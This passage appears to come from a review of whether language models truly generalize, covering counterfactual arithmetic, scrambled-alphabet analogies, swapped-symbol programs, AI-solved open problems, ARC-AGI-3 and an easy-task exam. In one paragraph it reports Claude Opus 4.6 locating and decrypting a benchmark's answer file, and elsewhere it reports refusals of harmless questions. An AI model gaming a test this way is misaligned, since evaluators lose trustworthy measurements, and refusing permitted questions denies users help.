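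In another of their examples, the model names a certain note of a famous tune, such as the second note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing to go through the usual key may be a sign of overfitting to it. This is a reasonable claim about familiarity, but in making it they concede that the model had more to do. Someone who knows the base-10 addition table by heart also has more to do when adding in base 9.

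They also think some of their variants were too easy. In the logic task, they made premises false by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could swap the word back and solve the original problem, so this variant disguises the problem more than it changes the rules. It also produced one of the smaller drops in the first table.

On most tasks, models that scored higher under the usual rules generally also scored higher under the changed ones. Adding digits to a sum, or asking for a later note of a tune, lowered scores under both sets of rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that some of the models' skill transferred to the changed rules, that ordinary benchmarks remain informative, and that a model can both reason and recite.

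They interpret the slow decline in base-10 accuracy as a sign of memorization. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points in base 10, compared with 24.0 in base 9 and 36.2 in base 8. But this argument depends on the scale. In log-odds, accuracy fell most in base 10, by 2.4, compared with 1.3 in base 9 and 1.6 in base 8. The difference between bases 8 and 9 is better evidence because accuracy fell more in base 8 on both scales.

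Few researchers have rerun these tasks on reasoning models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the changed-base sums in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, but as part of a causal reasoning test in which the model also receives a diagram of what affects what. GPT-5's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false answers, was 82.7 for the final outcome, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 65.4. They report no matching base-10 score, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has shrunk since GPT-4.

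### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute over letter puzzles also concerned hidden extra work. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most types of these puzzles, and argued that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

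Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material, so they gave it letter puzzles in a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. In one puzzle, the last letter moves one place along this alphabet. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "f z t n" should become "f z t j". A solver using the ordinary alphabet would answer "f z t o". In a harder form, the last letter moves two places, so "f z t n" becomes "f z t r". GPT-3 did worse with the made-up alphabet. Hodel and West also tested people, but only to confirm that the puzzles made sense.

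*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) is the largest study on this side. Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a row of symbols, and gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people. The prompt printed the alphabet even when it was the normal one, so the format stayed the same. On simple puzzles, the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet changed, while people's stayed high. On puzzles that combined several changes, such as doubled letters in reverse order, people and models did badly with any alphabet, so those puzzles are less useful for measuring the effect of familiarity.

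Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that using a scrambled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in the list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still fail. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up positions. GPT-4 then did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without code. Its errors followed a different but valid rule 46% of the time, compared with 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

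The two conditions differed in more than the use of code. The researchers prompted plain GPT-4 for the answer alone, with no explanation. The version with code usually wrote out long reasoning, and the researchers asked again whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. The version with code was also tested on only 60 puzzles of each spacing, so a 10-point gap between it and people could have gone unnoticed.

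Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks also limit the counting explanation. They asked the models which letter comes just before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models were usually right. This knowledge is most of what a solver needs to turn "f z t n" into "f z t j". Counting better explains the results on the two-place puzzles, which people also found harder.

The two sides' results are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell show that these GPT models' success with the ordinary alphabet did not carry over to a new one when they had to answer directly. Webb and colleagues show that GPT-4 could often find the rule when it had a way to look up positions, so the failures are poor evidence that it couldn't work out the analogy. Familiarity is still part of the explanation, since a model has to look up positions in the new alphabet partly because it knows only the old one by heart.

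### The same puzzles in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the puzzles to five newer models, with 600 puzzles for each spacing:

| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4, high effort** | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| **Kimi K3** | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 64.3% | 62.7% |
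| **GLM-5.3** | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the two-place puzzles in the experiment by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 made almost no errors. The better models can now solve such puzzles even when the alphabet is unfamiliar.

Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so the results can't show how much familiarity still matters. All the puzzles use the same scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023, and the puzzle files are public. This alphabet may have appeared in the training data of newer models, which would make the variant more familiar to them than it was to GPT-4. Generating a new scrambled alphabet would avoid this problem and take almost no effort.

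The weaker models' errors also vary widely by puzzle type. On the two-place puzzles, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right when it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, and averaged about 75% on the other five types. A general difficulty with the alphabet should have lowered all six scores. The model may have consistently read the repair puzzles in a way the answer key didn't accept, but Long and colleagues did not establish the cause.

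### Programs whose symbols change meaning

Programming languages allow a more controlled test, because their rules can be stated completely and a computer can calculate the correct result. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short programs in a small version of C and formal rules for every operation. The models had to predict the final value of each variable.

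In one version, common symbols exchange meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". Consider this program, where *i* starts at 0:

> while (i < 10) { i = i + 1; }

Under the standard rules, the loop runs ten times and *i* ends at 10. Under the swapped rules, the condition becomes 0 > 10, which is false, so the loop never runs and *i* stays at 0. The changed program can take less work than the original, although other programs will take more.

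Another version replaces the symbols and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in text. The programs behave as before, so this version only disguises them. Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked comprehension by having models match formal rules to plain descriptions. Most models scored close to 100% on all versions.

| Final values all correct | Standard | Rare symbols | Swapped meanings |
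|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini, with written steps** | 65% | 27% | 3% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| **o3-mini** | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Under the standard rules, a model can ignore the rules in the prompt and rely on its knowledge of C. Without any rules, GPT-5-mini got every program right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93% right. Both altered versions force the model to use the rules in the prompt, but only the swapped version contradicts what it learned about C, which makes the disguised version a useful control. QwQ-32B lost 12 points when the symbols were new and another 79 when familiar symbols had new meanings. Conflict with prior knowledge therefore hurt QwQ-32B much more than unfamiliar symbols did, which is consistent with the harm from misleading names in disguised games.

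Writing the same rules in a different formal notation, with fewer and larger steps, raised QwQ-32B's score with swapped meanings from 7% to 71%. The model could evidently override its usual reading of the symbols, but whether it did depended greatly on how the prompt stated the rules.

The splitting of rare symbols into several tokens doesn't seem to explain the drop in scores. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated that test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each take up one token, and its score with written steps fell from 21.8% to 19.3%.

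Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores partly reflect how short these programs were, with a median of 19 lines and about 20 execution steps. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines and about 190 steps, it scored 69% under the standard rules, 47% with rare symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. If every step carries the same risk of error, the standard and swapped scores correspond to errors on about 0.2% and 0.5% of steps. Over 20 steps, those rates would produce scores of 96% and 91%, and the gap would be much harder to detect.

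However, a model may do no better on a hard task under the usual rules than under altered ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for a complete record of each short program's execution, with every rule in order and every intermediate value. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this for only 32% of programs under the standard rules and 35% when the symbols had swapped meanings.

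## What the results say about generalization

When the meanings of program symbols were swapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro still predicted the results of nearly all the short programs, but on long ones it scored 30 points lower than under the standard rules. This could be called either generalization or a failure to generalize. Generalization means success on problems that differ from those in training, so claiming that a model does or does not generalize is not very informative without specifying how the problems differ and by how much.

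### Grades of generalization

Tests of language models cover five grades, from new questions of a familiar kind to problems that nobody has solved:

| Grade | What is new to the model | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unseen items** | The particular question | Held-out halves of a benchmark, newly written sets such as GSM1k, contest problems from after the cutoff, private questions |
| **Variants** | The numbers, names, symbols or rules of a known question | Templates, disguises, changed rules |
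| **Related benchmarks** | The source and style of the questions, but not the skill | Training on one benchmark and testing on another, such as MBPP and HumanEval |
| **New kinds of task** | The skill, or the way several skills combine | Games and programming languages that few texts describe |
| **Unsolved problems** | The solution, which is new to everyone | Open problems in mathematics and computer science |

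Most studies of familiarity test models on unseen items or variants. Success on these doesn't guarantee broader generalization. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on MuSR improved performance on its held-out mysteries but barely changed the score on a related benchmark.

A question's grade depends on the training corpus as well as on the question. Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet, for example, may be more familiar to models trained after GPT-3 than it was to GPT-3. Some boundaries between grades are also debatable. Adding in base 9 is a variant if the skill is defined as arithmetic, but closer to a new kind of task if the skill is defined as adding in base 10.

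Models also do not acquire skills in the order that students learn them in school. By November 2026, AI had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, while several models from leading developers still miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture.

### From a variant gap to "the model does not reason"

Mirzadeh and colleagues went from lower scores on variants to the hypothesis that language models can't reason logically. That inference needs three premises:

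1. Familiarity caused the gap.
2. A solver that reasons would have no gap.
3. The answers that the model still got right on the variants did not come from reasoning either.

The cause of a gap is often uncertain. Phi-2's gap on GSM-Symbolic, for example, vanished once a computer did the arithmetic.

Familiarity can cause gaps in people's scores too. The native Chinese speakers plainly reasoned about many of the little-known riddles, but they scored far higher on the ones they knew well.

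The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems by a method that works under any wording, and another 25% only because it remembers them. It scores 85% on the originals and 60% on the variants. The gap of 25 points measures what it remembered and says nothing about the 60%. A rough way to see what survives is to subtract the score expected from guessing:

share kept = (variant score − guessing) / (original score − guessing)

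| Model and test | Original | Variant | Guessing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini, swapped symbols** | 100% | 79% | about 0% | 79% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2, new riddles** | 95.8% | 64.9% | 25% | 56% |
| **GPT-4, adding in base 9** | 98.2% | 38.6% | about 0% | 39% |
| **MetaMath 13B, simple edits to training problems** | 32.3% | 7.3% | about 0% | 23% |

Some of what GPT-4 had learned about addition carried over to base 9, where it scored 38.6%. Habit would have produced base-10 answers, and there are too many possible sums for luck to explain the score. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a large gap between old and new riddles because its score on the old ones was unusually high. It solved nearly as many of the new ones as native speakers did.

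MetaMath comes closest to supporting the sceptical conclusion, since the edits removed its advantage on problems from the training half of MATH.

The share kept shows that a gap is compatible with partial transfer, which most of these studies found. But it does not measure reasoning, because any added difficulty lowers it just as a failure of transfer would, and the answers that remain correct may still depend on extensive training on the same kind of task.

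### From a solved open problem to "the model generalizes"

Open problems seem to avoid the trouble with familiarity, since no training corpus can contain a solution that nobody has found. AI companies are racing to solve the most prominent ones to demonstrate what their models can do, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. To go from one solved problem to a general claim about the model, though, takes four premises:

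1. Nobody had published a solution.
2. The decisive ideas came from the model, not from people working on the problem.
3. The method was not one the model had learned from other problems.
4. Success on this problem predicts success on others.

If nobody had published a solution to a problem, a model can't have recalled the answer, but it could still have recalled the method. It is also hard to establish that no solution had been published.

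#### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers, which was useful but didn't test whether it could solve unsolved problems.

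A model that can search the web doesn't need to have such a paper in its training data. Huxiu's commentary on AI testing, *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026) ("Why is the progress of large models getting harder to measure?"), describes what Claude Opus 4.6 did when it got stuck on a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research. It identified the benchmark, found a readable copy of the encrypted answer file and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

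AI systems have since solved several Erdős problems that had no known solution. In *FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI found even these results hard to interpret, because it was unclear how significant the problems were and how hard people had tried to solve them. An open problem that few people have seriously tried may take less work to solve than an exam question, so openness is a poor measure of difficulty.

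#### Navier–Stokes and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The training data could not have included a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century.

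The proof is correct, but there is a dispute over where its method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the decisive ideas, and the result is weaker evidence about what the model can do from its training alone.

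A solver can also benefit from knowing much less than a method. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it. Such a rumour suggests that the problem is within reach, and perhaps which approach might work. Similarly, an exam candidate benefits from hearing which questions have short solutions.

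In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

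In one respect this is better evidence than most open problems provide, because many published results assumed that the hypothesis was true. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have been wrong, much as a model that adds in base 10 out of habit is wrong in base 9. The model therefore could not have recalled the answer, both because the problem was open and because the prevailing view was false. It may still have recalled methods. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that once someone had the central idea, much of the remaining proof could be completed with familiar tools.

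Human mathematicians also build proofs from methods they learned elsewhere, so using a recalled method is not a flaw, but it does narrow the claim about generalization. These proofs show that AI can solve famous problems whose solutions it can't have seen. Determining how far the solutions are from anything in the training corpus requires comparing each proof with the earlier literature.

#### The Fields medallists' letter

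Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists released a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, quotes their objection that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. That work would show whether a method was new or recalled. Huxiu points out that a proof checker can't replace it, because a checker confirms that an argument is valid without showing where the idea came from. An apparently new idea may combine several known methods or rediscover a result from an obscure paper.

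The signatories also call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Psychometricians would call this an objection about construct validity. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the letter but not with ranking understanding above problem-solving. Many mathematicians, Gowers included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to it. Gowers also writes that language models can clearly prove interesting theorems without the insight into how humans find proofs that his research group had been looking for. So whichever aim matters more, a solved problem need not be strong evidence that a model works as people do.

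Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the letter in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, as it did with some very long human proofs. If so, mathematicians will only be able to judge which methods were new long after the results are announced.

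Open problems also have practical limits as tests. Each can be used only once, and because nobody has solved it, nobody can write a matched original for it or measure human performance on it. Tao describes good open problems as a resource that AI companies are mining faster than it renews.

#### One success and the next

Announcements report the problems that AI solved and seldom the ones it tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore treats results such as the one on the unit distance problem (how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart) as existence proofs. They show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but not how often it will. Epoch AI's list of open problems, sorted by significance, is a better basis for a forecast because the problems were chosen in advance, so failures are counted too.

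### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a more controlled test of new kinds of task. It was made by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the successors to Chollet's ARC puzzles, and consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. In keeping with Chollet's definitions, the games assume only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist.

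ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all the games. This doesn't mean that each person solved every game. For the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the equivalent claim meant at least two people had solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scores then rose very quickly:

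| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra, September 2026** | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026** | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures are ARC Prize's results as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

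Both columns describe the same model on the same kind of games, so unfamiliarity can't explain the 30 to 37 points between them. Much of the apparent failure to handle new games was due to losing track of earlier work. OpenAI had found the same thing in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

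#### What practice could explain

The scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so models are unlikely to have memorized them. But a model could have practiced on similar games, because ARC Prize has released public games and recordings of models playing them, and a developer could generate thousands more in the same style. Such practice could teach a model to test each control once, to watch for counters and to expect keys, doors and patrols. It could not teach the specific rules of an unpublished game, except where they repeat the rules of a public one.

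ARC Prize had seen signs of this with its earlier puzzles. In December 2025 it reported that Gemini 3, given ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of numbers, referred in its reasoning to the colours ARC normally assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and warned that such knowledge could raise scores even on private puzzles. The best commercial model it had verified by then scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

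ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are far simpler than the real world. Its analysis of the model does not discuss practice on similar games.

On 96% of levels in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. Either inferring rules quickly or recognizing a familiar type of game could produce this result, so it doesn't show which the model did. The people in the comparison had not been chosen for their experience with puzzles.

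The programs Astra wrote while playing suggest a mixture of familiar methods and new learning. In a version of the test that allowed it to run code, Astra played a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. It surely learned maze search, a textbook method, in training, but it had to find out the rules of this game. A good further test would use games that break common conventions, for example one where picking up a key locks the door. If models needed many more actions than people on those games, practice would be a likely reason for their efficiency on conventional ones.

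A ceiling effect may also hide any remaining disadvantage from unfamiliarity, since GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted setup at all six levels of reasoning effort.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks that people find easy. The Google team wrote 136 new questions and three variants of each. The variants change names, order or layout but are meant to need the same steps. Just over half of the questions include a picture. One task is to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Four people tried the original version of each question, and at least three of them got it right.

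Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers the researchers estimated how often it would succeed on one attempt, how often it would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts at a family (four attempts at each of the four versions), and how often it would get all 16 right:

| Model | One attempt | At least 1 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
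| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability but mostly fail to use it consistently. The middle column only weakly supports this, because a model gets credit for the whole family if it answers one version correctly once. The failure rates also do not represent ordinary tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed.

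#### Unreliability

If GPT-6.2 Astra failed at random on 2.2% of attempts, it would get all 16 attempts right on only about 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4%, so its failures must be concentrated in a few questions. It got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so there were almost no questions that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Its failures come mainly from about 11 of the 544 questions, which it nearly always gets wrong.

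Other models were less consistent. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. Smaller models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different answer. Refusals to answer harmless questions lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by another 4.4 points.

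#### Unfamiliarity

The exam has no variant gap in the usual sense, because the researchers wrote the first versions and the variants at about the same time, leaving no familiar originals to compare with. Among the top 12 models, scores on the two differed by at most 4.5 points, and the first version was failed most often in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance.

Some errors look like habit. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and either solved the well-known form of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. This figure is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, classified the errors. The 8% also includes mistakes unrelated to famous puzzles.

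#### Weak vision

Misread pictures account for about 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for getting all 16 right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. If careless reasoning had caused the vision errors, more reasoning should have removed more of them.

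People had the opposite pattern to models. On the full set of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%), where models did best. How easy a question is for people is evidently a poor guide to how easy it is for models, which limits what human tests can establish about matched difficulty. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. Human reviewers had judged the four versions equivalent, but the people who took the exam saw only the first version from each family, so nobody measured whether that variant was also harder for people.

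Weak vision is therefore the best explanation for most of the errors, followed by unreliability, especially in smaller models. Unfamiliarity may still cause some of the weak vision, because overlapping keys on a ring or a crooked arrow may be rare in the pictures models learned from. Researchers could test this by showing both models and people the same objects in common and unusual arrangements.
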